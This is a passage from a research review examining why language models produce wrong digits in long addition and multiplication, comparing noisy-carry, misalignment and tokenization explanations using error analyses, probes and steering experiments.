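The experiment shows that the model can use a number supplied in this form. Štefánik and colleagues present it as evidence that a precise wave pattern determines accuracy, but the blended vector contains the right answer, so it would help a model that had dropped a carry or retrieved the wrong product as well as one that had blurred the correct result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imprecision caused the error. The percentages are upper estimates because they come from the best blend for each layer, operation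 and probe.

A better test would sharpen the state without supplying the answer, for example by moving it toward the clean vector for the number it already resembles most. If blur causes the errors, sharpening should correct many answers. If the model has calculated the wrong number, sharpening should only raise that number's probability.

### Almost no tests on long numbers

Of the intervention studies by Zhu, Levy, Kantamneni, Baeumel, Štefánik and their colleagues, only the one by Zhu and colleagues uses operands longer than three digits, and it stops at four. Most of the others use numbers that are single tokens, so attention doesn't have to collect an operand's digits from several positions or match up tokens that cover different columns. Both steps become harder as numbers get longer.

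The most useful hint about longer numbers comes from Gemma 2 9B, which writes its answer one digit at a time because each digit is a separate token. Baeumel and colleagues examined the model just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The group of neurons for the hundreds was large and lasted to the final layer. A group for the tens appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly vanished, and there was no group for the units. The researchers think the tens group may check for a carry.

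If Gemma works the same way on longer numbers, it never needs to represent the overall size of a number like 48,213,975 precisely. To write each digit, it would need only the digits in that column and a reliable carry from the right. Patching single digits of eight-digit operands, as Zhu and colleagues did with four-digit ones, would be a straightforward way to test whether it uses the digits in each column.

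## Which digits of the answer come out wrong

Few interventions have tested numbers longer than three digits, so most of the evidence about longer numbers comes from models' wrong answers. Each number code would produce a different pattern of errors, so the position and size of a wrong digit can help identify the code. In long sums, models mostly err by shifting an operand or getting a single carry wrong, whereas in products they mostly get the middle digits wrong.

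### Long sums

Bie and colleagues sorted the errors from their tests on sums of up to 100 digits and found two common kinds.

In a misalignment, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. An answer counted as misaligned if its first six or more digits matched the sum produced by some shift of up to ten places. Random digits would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

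In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 482 + 213 = 695, the tens digits add up to 9, and a wrong carry gives 795. In 482 + 223 = 705, the tens digits add up to 10, and a missed carry gives 605.

These two kinds accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, the share was between 55.6% and 77.5%. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

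Misalignments are hard to explain by imprecise representations of the operands. The most common shifts were one and three places, and a match over six digits at those shifts requires several exact digits from both numbers. The model has the digits but lines them up in the wrong columns.

Tokenization seems to contribute to this misalignment. The most common shift was three places in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, and one place in the Gemini models and Gemma, which appear to have one token per digit, so in both cases the operand moved by exactly one token. GPT-5 was also noticeably more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three, so that no token held only one or two digits. Lost precision can't explain this pattern, because it would make 51-digit numbers slightly harder than 50-digit ones. Grouping digits may still help overall, since the models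 with single-digit tokens misaligned operands more often.

Errors at close carries seem largely independent of one another. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and counted how many of these carries a model got right before its first mistake. The counts were roughly what we would expect if the model had a fixed probability p of making a mistake at each close carry, which makes the chance of getting n close carries right (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model that solves half of the problems with 15 close carries has a p of about 4.5%. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

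As with noisy digits in a digit-wise code, a fixed error rate alone is enough to make longer sums less accurate. But all the problems in this test had the same number of close carries, so the test can't show whether the error rate rises in longer sums.

Close carries also put most wrong digits in the middle, because they can affect any digit of the sum except the last. In a 75-digit sum, 73 of those 74 digits lie between the first and the last.

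### Carry errors and boundary errors

Close carry errors look very much like the boundary errors that can turn 499 into 599 in a periodic code with a circle for every power of ten. A model that represented 695 and 705 correctly but read the hundreds digit with a little noise could write 795 and 605 instead. So the same wrong answer could come from a mistaken carry or from a small error in reading the correct sum.

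The two explanations predict different results for a sum such as 199 + 199 = 398. The answer is close to 400, where the hundreds digit changes, but the tens column adds up to 19, including the carry from the units, so it clearly carries. A model that represents the sum imprecisely could still answer 498, while a model that is uncertain only about close carries should get it right. Column sums of 0 allow the same test for answers just above a boundary.

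Such columns are rare. In sums of two random numbers, about 1% of columns add up to 0 or 19, compared with 19% that add up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were much more frequent than any other combination of wrong digit and neighbouring column sum. But these are raw counts, which would favour close carries under either explanation. Error rates per column would be more informative.

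If a model encodes each digit separately, noise in that code would make digits off by one regardless of the sum of the column to their right. The errors are concentrated where that sum is 9 or 10, which is evidence against misread digits as the main cause.

### Sums of several short numbers

Levy and Geva used shorter numbers but more of them in each sum. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 additions with seven operands and totals of at most 1,000, so nearly every number was a single token. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit. GPT-4o showed similar patterns on sums of 20 numbers.

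The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, but a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. If the model encoded only magnitude, 831 and 834 would be the more likely errors. Short periodic codes fit the errors better because they preserve the last digit. The errors also resemble those of GPT-J, whose wrong answers to two-digit sums were usually off by exactly ten.

But a model that represents every operand exactly could make the same errors. The units digits of seven numbers can add up to as much as 63, so the carry into the tens can be anything from 0 to 6. If the model gets that carry wrong by one, the answer is off by 10, and if it gets the next carry wrong by one, the answer is off by 100. Wen and colleagues also found off-by-one carry errors in sums of several numbers. Levy and Geva suggest that the model seems to misread one input digit, which would also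 produce errors that are multiples of 10 and 100. Counting errors in the answers can't distinguish between these causes.

The second experiment involves no carries. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
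| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

If the model compared positions on a number line, pairs that differ in the units would be by far the hardest, because they are at most 9 apart. Pairs that differ in the hundreds are at least 100 apart and should be easy, yet they had the highest error rate. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use a magnitude code to compare numbers. A digit-wise code fits better because it treats all places alike, although it doesn't explain why the tens had the fewest errors.

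### Products fail in the middle

In multiplication, language models get the middle digits of the answer wrong more often than the others. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply two numbers of 3 to 5 digits each. They put spaces between the digits so that each digit was its own token, and measured accuracy at each position of the answer.

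Accuracy was above 95% at the first and last positions and fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing. This U-shaped curve appeared in both models, was deeper for longer numbers, and persisted as the training set grew from 6,480 to 64,800 examples.

The generalized helix predicts this shape, because it has no component for the middle digits.

Deng and colleagues explain the U-shape by how many input digits each answer digit requires. They kept a few digits of the operands, set the rest to zero, and checked how often the product still had the right digit at a given position. For 27 × 38, the 7 and the 8 are enough to show the answer ends in 6. A few leading digits usually narrow the first digit down well, but they don't always determine it. For 93 × 47, they give 90 × 40 = 3,600, while the true product is 4,371. No small set of input digits reliably gives the middle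 digits. With only a few digits kept, the best scores across answer positions formed the same U-shape as the models' accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn the easiest shortcuts first.

### Counting the work in each column

The difference in difficulty is easy to see in a worked example. In long multiplication, each digit of one number meets each digit of the other, and each such pair gives a partial product. Two four-digit numbers have 16 partial products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation column by column. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, then column k has the sum

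sₖ = the total of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column, rₖ₋₁, gives the column total. Its last digit is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋.

The table applies this to 4821 × 3975 = 19,163,475.

| Place in the answer | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
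| Tens | 2 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 63 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| Thousands | 4 | 97 | 6 | 103 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3 | 106 | 10 | 116 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | 60 | 11 | 71 | 1 |
| Millions | 1 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Ten millions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The thousands column uses all eight input digits. Its four partial products are 3, 18, 56 and 20, and an error of one in any of them changes the answer digit. The carry of 6 into this column depends on six more partial products, so the 3 in the answer depends on ten of the sixteen, while the units digit depends on only one.

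The digits on the left depend on even more partial products, because carries reach them from every column to their right, but a model can usually estimate them. Rounding to 4,800 × 4,000 gives 19.2 million, and both leading digits are correct. Rounding doesn't help with the thousands, so the middle digits require the most computation even if the model represents both operands exactly.

Training runs follow this order of difficulty closely. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the units digit of the answer first. It quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions, and it got fewer than 1% of whole answers right. A twelve-layer network failed in the same way. The two-layer network's size was not the obstacle, because it solved every problem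 when they trained it with written intermediate steps that they gradually removed.

The number of partial products in a column doesn't fully explain which digits come out wrong. The millions column has only one, the same as the units column, yet the network never learned the millions digit. This is probably because the carry into the millions depends on all the columns to the right.

### Separating the operands from the calculation

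Both explanations predict a U-shape, so the shape alone can't show whether imprecise operands cause the errors. A better test is to change the calculation while keeping the operands the same length. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) did this with transformers trained on five-digit numbers. When both numbers could have any digits, accuracy was lowest at the two middle positions, where the most partial products overlap. When only the last digit of the multiplier varied and the rest were zeros, accuracy was high at every position, with a slight dip where carries occur. The other number still had five digits, and the model could use them precisely enough when each answer digit needed only one partial product and a carry.

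Comparing operations gives a similar result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested operands of 1 to 15 digits and found that models could add large numbers but not multiply them. Exact sums and products both depend on every digit of the operands, so imprecise representations of the operands should cause errors in both. But this doesn't rule out lost precision, because a product is about twice as long as its operands. A model that assembled the whole answer in one hidden state might not have enough precision for the product, even if it had enough for the operands.

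The layout of the problem also affects accuracy. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a multiplication model with 4.8 million parameters. With no separator between digits, the model got 1% of answers completely right, and the middle columns never converged. With a space token between digits, it got 89% completely right, and the remaining errors were almost always off by one. The spaces didn't make the numbers easier to represent, but they gave the model more positions in which to compute.

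### A last digit that general models miss

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) report a result that seems to contradict the U-shape. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B without training them on multiplication, and gave each only two solved examples in the prompt. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and measured its average confidence in the correct digit. The table shows the results for products of two five-digit numbers, averaged over ten problems.

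| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit after the correct earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models find the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with 2, like the true answer, 232,064. Rounding doesn't always work, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of the numbers being multiplied. For example, 3,162² is 9,998,244, but 3,163² is 10,004,569.

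The low confidence in the last digit is surprising, because finding it takes only a single-digit multiplication. Training explains much of the difference from Deng and colleagues' results. Their models were trained on thousands of products, which strongly favored learning the simple rule for the last digit. A general-purpose model may never have learned to apply it.

A model that writes from left to right also has to detect when it has reached the last digit. A product of two three-digit numbers can have five or six digits. For 592 × 392, both Llama models were most likely to end the answer where the sixth digit should have been. They may be able to compute that 2 × 2 is 4 but fail to detect that the 4 comes next.

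When the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, confidence in the last digit more than doubled in all three models, although calculating that digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. They speculate that mistakes in the text so far change a model's internal states, which leads to further errors.

The U-shape shows which digits a model learns easily when trained on multiplication, while Gambardella and colleagues' results show what a model writes without that training. Imprecise representations of the operands probably don't cause the errors in the last digit, because each operand's last digit has its own token in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

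### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

*Close enough?* tested five small open models on 16,991 products, with operands of up to three and four digits. The models had to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size.

In the tens column, 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% expected by chance. But in the ten-thousands column, 64% of wrong digits were off by one, as were 85% in the hundred-thousands column, though there was less data for these two columns.

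The paper links the parity pattern to periodic codes, in which a period-2 feature could survive when finer information is lost. But a period-2 feature of the whole number gives only the parity of the units digit. Preserving the parity of the tens digit requires a feature with period 20 or a separate odd-even component for that digit. A code with such a component would be digit-wise, but it would differ somewhat from the simple circle of ten points, where a small disturbance changes a digit by one and so always changes its parity.

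This finding may not generalize to other models. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. However, those last two models got fewer than 30% of the products right, and a model that is mostly guessing may not show any pattern.

### Written working, tools and the newest models

Most of the results so far come from models that had to write the answer directly, although Bie and colleagues' prompt might not stop a reasoning model from working through the sum before replying.

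Written working usually helps. Deng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to multiply by several written methods and compared them with direct answers.

| Method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 73.1% |
| Standard long multiplication | 3 | 86.3% |
| Repeated addition | 3 | 91.3% |
| Lattice method | 5 | 94.4% |
| Egyptian multiplication | 8 | 98.3% |

The operands are the same in every row, so the model must have access to their digits even when it answers directly and gets the product wrong. When it writes out steps, it has less to work out before each digit. It can also retrieve the operands a few digits at a time, so these results don't rule out that direct answers rely on a less precise summary of the operands.

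Longer written working gives a model more room to calculate but also more chances to make mistakes, and for addition the gain can be small. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of 2-, 4- and 6-digit numbers. Written working significantly improved accuracy only for the final version, by 6.2 percentage points. The comparison excluded problems the model didn't finish within 2,048 tokens, which often happened with the final version on six-digit sums.

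When a model uses a tool, most of the calculation happens outside the network. In Bie and colleagues' tests, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

The newest models can handle much longer numbers. In April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through 8-digit multiplication, while smaller models collapsed at 4 digits and all of them failed at 15. By the end of October, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, had compared ten language models on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so these results aren't comparable to those for direct answers.

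| Model | Correct out of 220 | Where the errors were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | Sums of 300 or 1,000 digits |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | Sums of 300 or 1,000 digits |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 | Mostly long sums and products that used up the token limit |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 | – |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, direct | 23 | – |

The smallest model did worse when it wrote out its working, getting only 3 problems right. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and well within the token limit, and Mohsenvand notes that they had the same form as its correct ones.

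The three strongest models got every product right, including those of two 20-digit numbers. A model has to copy all 40 digits of the operands correctly to do this, whether it multiplies them in writing or passes them to a calculator. So, at least for numbers of that length, the exact digits remain available in its hidden states, even if no single state holds them all.

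## Whether imprecise internal quantities cause the wrong digits

Wen and colleagues come closest to testing the third link of the precision hypothesis, that imprecision produces the wrong digits. They study the carry, which the model has to compute, rather than the operands it reads.

### A carry with noise in it

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and required it to answer directly. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every hidden state they examined followed only correct digits, and no error could result from an earlier one.

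A column's carry potential, which rounds down to its true carry, is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. One of the paper's examples uses longer numbers:

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060.

The digits in the millions column add up to 18. The columns to its right add up to 7, 18, 17, 20, 5 and 10, so Φ is 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.017 plus smaller terms, or about 0.899. The carry is therefore 0, and the correct millions digit is 8. Qwen3-4B wrote 9, as if Φ had reached 1.

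Wen and colleagues suppose that the model works with a noisy estimate, Φ + ε, and rounds that down instead. The noise ε follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the carry comes out too low when ε is below −δ, and too high when ε is at least 1 − δ. The chance of an error is the sum of the two:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The table shows the formula's results for σ = 0.05, the value that fits Qwen3-4B.

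| Φ | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.02 | 34% |
| 1.05 | 16% |
| 1.10 | 2% |
| 1.50 | almost 0 |
| 1.99 | 42% |

Noise of this size also limits how far to the right a digit can matter. Three digits add up to at most 27, so the next column can contribute up to 2.7 to Φ, the second up to 0.27 and the third only 0.027. The third contribution is smaller than the noise, so it is mostly lost. This roughly agrees with Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), who found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models estimate a carry from the next column alone, though they explain the limit by a shortcut rather than by noise.

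### How well the formula fits

The observed error rates do rise near whole numbers and fall between them, a shape Wen and colleagues compare to a row of bathtubs. The fitted curve has an R² of 0.80. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers, with σ again about 0.05, and in Gemma 3 4B on 10-digit numbers, with σ about 0.07. The size of the errors is also consistent with imprecision, since 657 of the 705 wrong digits (93%) at the fifth position of Qwen3-4B's answers were off by one.

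The formula works less well at the ends of the answer, where the error rates followed a different pattern. This is expected for the last digit, which receives no carry. Its Φ is 0, so the formula would give it a 50% error rate, even though a carry can't fall below zero. The noisy carry is therefore an explanation for errors in the middle digits in particular.

The fitted noise also seems too small to explain the number of errors. If the fractional parts of Φ are spread evenly, the formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ, or 4% per digit. About two thirds of 11-digit answers would then be entirely correct. In the paper's error-correction tests, Qwen3-4B got about 14% of digits wrong before correction, and only 28% of its answers were entirely correct. The curve may therefore be better at describing where carry errors concentrate than how often they occur.

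### Steering the carry

To test for a causal effect, Wen and colleagues took columns whose digit sum ends in 3, so that the answer digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They averaged the final-layer states for each case and steered individual states along the line from the first average to the second.

| Φ | Correct digit | Digit written | Steering needed to switch it |
|---|---|---|---|
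| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong digits, both with Φ close to 2, switched with less steering than the two correct ones, as the noisy carry model predicts. But there are only four examples, and the steering direction runs from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5, so steering along it would favour 5 over 4 even in a model with no continuous carry. In the last layer, just before the output, the test mainly shows that the model only slightly favoured the wrong digits over neighbouring ones, and doesn't show that an imprecise carry was the cause.

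### Supplying the true carry

In another experiment, the researchers tried to find out which part of the calculation fails. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the current column's sum and another to read Φ. They computed an answer digit from the two readings, then replaced one reading with its true value and computed the digit again.

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct | Correct where the model was wrong | Correct where the model was right |
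|---|---|---|---|---|
| From probe | From probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| From probe | True | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True | From probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helps more than supplying the true column sum, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. However, the true values went into a formula outside the model, so the table compares two probes and provides little direct evidence about what the model would have written.

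The carry also accounts for fewer of the model's errors than the overall accuracy suggests. With the true carry supplied, the digit is right whenever the column-sum probe is right, and with the true column sum supplied, as in the last row, it is right whenever the carry probe is right. Among the digits the model got wrong, the two probes were therefore right about equally often, 69.3% of the time for the column sum and 65.4% for the carry. Most of the gap in overall accuracy, 96.0% against 90.5%, comes from digits the model got right, where the carry probe made more mistakes than the column-sum probe. Some of those mistakes probably occur because the carry probe has to predict a continuous value. In a separate test at one position, a probe for the whole-number carry was right 96.8% of the time, while a probe for Φ, rounded down, was right 92.1% of the time.

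The researchers also used the two probes to correct the model's answers. They overruled a digit only if no carry within 0.1 of the reading of Φ could explain it, which raised digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. A probe that predicted the right digit directly reached 89.1%, and it did better than the carry method in Qwen3-8B. The hidden state evidently contains information about the right digit even when the model writes a wrong one. Štefánik and colleagues found the same for multiplication and division errors, but this doesn't identify the cause of the errors in either case.

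### Blurred operands and blurred carries

A wrong digit could come from an imprecise operand or an imprecise carry, and the evidence for the carry is much stronger. If the model represented the operands' digits imprecisely, the sum of the current column should be wrong too. Wen and colleagues used a probe to pick the column's exact sum from the 28 possibilities, and it was correct 89% of the time on an equal mix of right and wrong answer digits. Even if the probe made no mistakes on the right digits, it must have been correct for nearly 79% of the wrong ones. So in most of these errors, the model's internal state still reflects the exact sum of the three operand digits.

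The errors cluster near whole-number values of Φ, which supports the same conclusion, because a misread digit in the current column would change the answer as easily at Φ = 1.5 as at Φ = 1.0. Most of the errors are also off by one, but this is weaker evidence because misreading a digit by one would have the same effect.

The carry also seems to form late. In Qwen3-4B, both the column sum and Φ became much easier to read at layer 24 of 36. The carry's readability rose most sharply in the outputs of the attention blocks, which suggests that attention gathers the information needed for the carry from the operands shortly before the model writes the digit.

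*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) also found column sums and signs of a carry in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Dalton points out that Yan did not show that the model uses this carry information. The same caution applies to much of the evidence from Qwen3-4B.

The two faults are related, because Φ is a sum of parts of the operands. In the 12-digit example, Φ equals 0.672825 + 0.089834 + 0.136401, where each term is one operand's digits to the right of the millions column, read as a fraction. A rough magnitude code for those digits would make Φ noisy. The model would then use each digit exactly in its own column but only roughly in the carries for the columns to its left.

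### Whether the noise grows with length

If the original hypothesis is right, σ should grow as operands get longer, but the clearest change Wen and colleagues measured came from adding more numbers.

| Numbers added | Fitted σ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 |

With σ at 0.25, even a potential of 1.5, which is as far as possible from a whole number, gives a wrong carry about 5% of the time. The noise grows fivefold while the largest possible Φ grows only from 3 to 5, so the wider range can't account for the increase in noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that the noise grows because attention has to combine more digits and picks up each one less clearly.

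They write that longer operands also raise the noise, but give no figures. The σ of 0.05 for 12-digit numbers comes from Qwen3-8B, a larger model, so comparing it with the 10-digit result for Qwen3-4B doesn't isolate the effect of length. Bie and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of close carry errors within long sums, which also gives no sign that noise builds up along a number.

Mathematically, longer numbers also don't need a more precise carry. With three operands, Φ stays below 3 whether they have 10 digits or 100, and the distant columns contribute almost nothing. Longer numbers could still add noise by making it harder for attention to find the right columns. Fitting σ for a single model on sums of three numbers, separately for 10, 20 and 40 digits, would test this.

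The noise doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the network design either. Wen and colleagues examined small networks that other researchers had trained only on addition. A partly trained network showed the bathtub pattern, while in a fully trained one the states for different digits formed more separate clusters.

### Running totals of small numbers

Work on longer sums of small numbers also suggests that the problem is in the quantities a model computes. In 13 + 24 + 41, a model could form the subtotal 37 at the second plus sign and add 41 to it later. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for such subtotals in Qwen-72B by training probes to pick the correct one from ten possibilities. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the best accuracy at each plus sign.

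| Position | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 75% | 37% |

When the probes had to read exact totals from a much wider range, their accuracy dropped sharply after the second addition. The operands had no more than three digits, so their size can't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues describe it as a loss of resolution that contributes to wrong answers.

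The early layers kept the subtotals better. They also seem to compute the subtotals regardless of the task, because a prompt to ignore the formula and answer "apple" left the early readings unchanged and lowered the later ones. A poor reading in the later layers therefore doesn't mean the whole model has lost the subtotal.

To test whether the model uses the subtotals, Chen and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the first number. Those tokens could then get information about the number only through the plus sign after it. Qwen-72B still solved some sums of one-digit numbers, though clearly fewer than before. Because that plus sign follows only one number, the test shows that a plus sign can pass on an operand, but not that the model uses subtotals.

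Another result is evidence against a simple running total. In a + b + c + d, the sum b + c + d became readable before the full sum. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model adding one number after another, but a left-to-right total would have passed through a + b + c. Perhaps the model doesn't form an exact subtotal at every sign, in which case the low readings would reflect a missing subtotal more than an imprecise one.

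### Looking only one column ahead

Wrong carries can also come from a rule that uses precise digits but too few of them. Baeumel and colleagues propose that a model predicts the carry into each digit by checking only the next column to the right. In a sum of two numbers, that column's digits determine the carry unless they add up to 9. The carry then depends on whether the column itself receives a carry, which the model doesn't check, so it guesses at random. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the rule gives a first digit of 3 or 4 with equal probability.

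They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with sets of 100 sums of two three-digit numbers. The models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) and without one (256 + 142 = 398). The models did well when the tens digits alone determined the first digit. Consistent with this, a probe could read the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time while the models were writing the hundreds digit, but it could read the tens digit much more often.

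Grouping digits into longer tokens didn't remove the limit. Llama 3 8B writes the answer to a six-digit sum as two three-digit tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

The rule predicts accuracy less exactly than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97% to 98% they measured for Gemma and the 95% to 97% for Mistral. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. In random numbers, 10% of digit pairs add up to 9, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma did better, perhaps because it gets some information from the column after next.

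A strict one-column rule and a noisy carry are hard to tell apart because they fail on the same problems, such as 147 + 255, where Φ at the hundreds is 1.02, just above the carry threshold of 1. They are even harder to tell apart with three operands. Suppose a model reads the next column exactly and assumes average digits for everything beyond it. Its error in Φ is the difference between the real and average contributions of the ignored columns. For random digits, this error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the σ fitted to Qwen3-4B. The model would get the carry wrong about 28% of the time at Φ = 1.02 and never at 1.10, compared with 34% and 2% for the noise formula. The apparent noise could therefore come from a model that reads digits exactly but looks only a short way ahead.

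Two details favour noise. With five operands, ignoring the distant columns would explain a σ of only about 0.06, far below the measured 0.25. And in the 12-digit example, the next column adds up to 7 and a carry could add at most 2 to it, so reading that column exactly would have been enough to rule out a carry, but Qwen3-4B added one anyway. This is only one error, and a better test would keep the next column fixed and vary the one after it. For example, if the next column of two operands adds up to 9 and the one after it adds up to 18 or 10, with no further carry, Φ is about 1.08 or 1.00. Noise of 0.05 predicts error rates of about 5% and 50% respectively, while the one-column rule predicts the same rate for both.

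### Columns that don't line up

Noise in the carry does not explain the misaligned operands that make up most of GPT-5's errors in long sums, because shifting a number changes many digits at once. It also does not explain a pattern that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 in 2024. When digits were grouped from the left and the answer was longer than the operands, the model always got the fourth digit wrong, which is the first digit of the answer's second token. The wrong digit was only slightly more likely to be off by one than by some other amount, and accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries. An imprecise carry should have made off-by-one errors clearly more common and made accuracy depend on the number of carries. The way the tokens line up is a more likely cause.

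### Products

The noisy carry model doesn't transfer well to multiplication. *Close enough?* fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's answers to all 8,100 two-digit by two-digit multiplications. The best fit had a σ of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, so a flat line at the average error rate would have fit better. Carries still matter, since accuracy was generally lower on problems that needed more of them.

A noisy carry is even harder to reconcile with Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits, most of which have the same parity as the correct digit. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can account for at most 7.3% of the wrong digits in that column. Even for products of two three-digit numbers, which the model got right only 26.5% of the time, 91% of wrong hundreds digits also had the correct parity. Off-by-one errors dominate only in the highest columns, where a noisy carry remains plausible.

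One reason for the poor fit may be that the noisy carry model assumes the column sum is right before any carry is added. In addition problems, that sum involves only a few digits, but multiplication also requires computing products. In 99 × 99, the tens column is the sum of two products of 81, or 162, and a mistake in either product can change the digit before any carry is added. Carries also span a much wider range in multiplication, so a single level of noise may not suit all of them.

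Another explanation for wrong middle digits, which show up as a U-shaped dip in accuracy, is that multiplication has long dependencies. Bai and colleagues point out that a model needs to keep only each column's total, including the incoming carry, rather than every partial product. They used probes for this total to check whether their networks took all the necessary partial products into account. The network trained by gradually removing intermediate steps did, while the one with ordinary training did not. The second network had never learned to assemble the total needed for the middle digits, which is a more basic failure than representing it imprecisely.

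*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that even this difficulty comes from the layout, not from multiplication itself. If the partial products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. But language models read numbers as a single line of tokens, so the digits that must be combined for a middle column remain far apart, no matter how precisely the model represents each one.

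## What happens when training changes the number code

If imprecise number codes cause wrong digits, a more precise code should reduce errors. Researchers have tested this by editing number vectors, adding training targets, designing codes by hand and changing how problems are written. Better accuracy alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because a new code can also make the calculation easier to learn. For example, if the old code already identified every number exactly, added precision can't explain the gain.

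### Repairing four misread numbers

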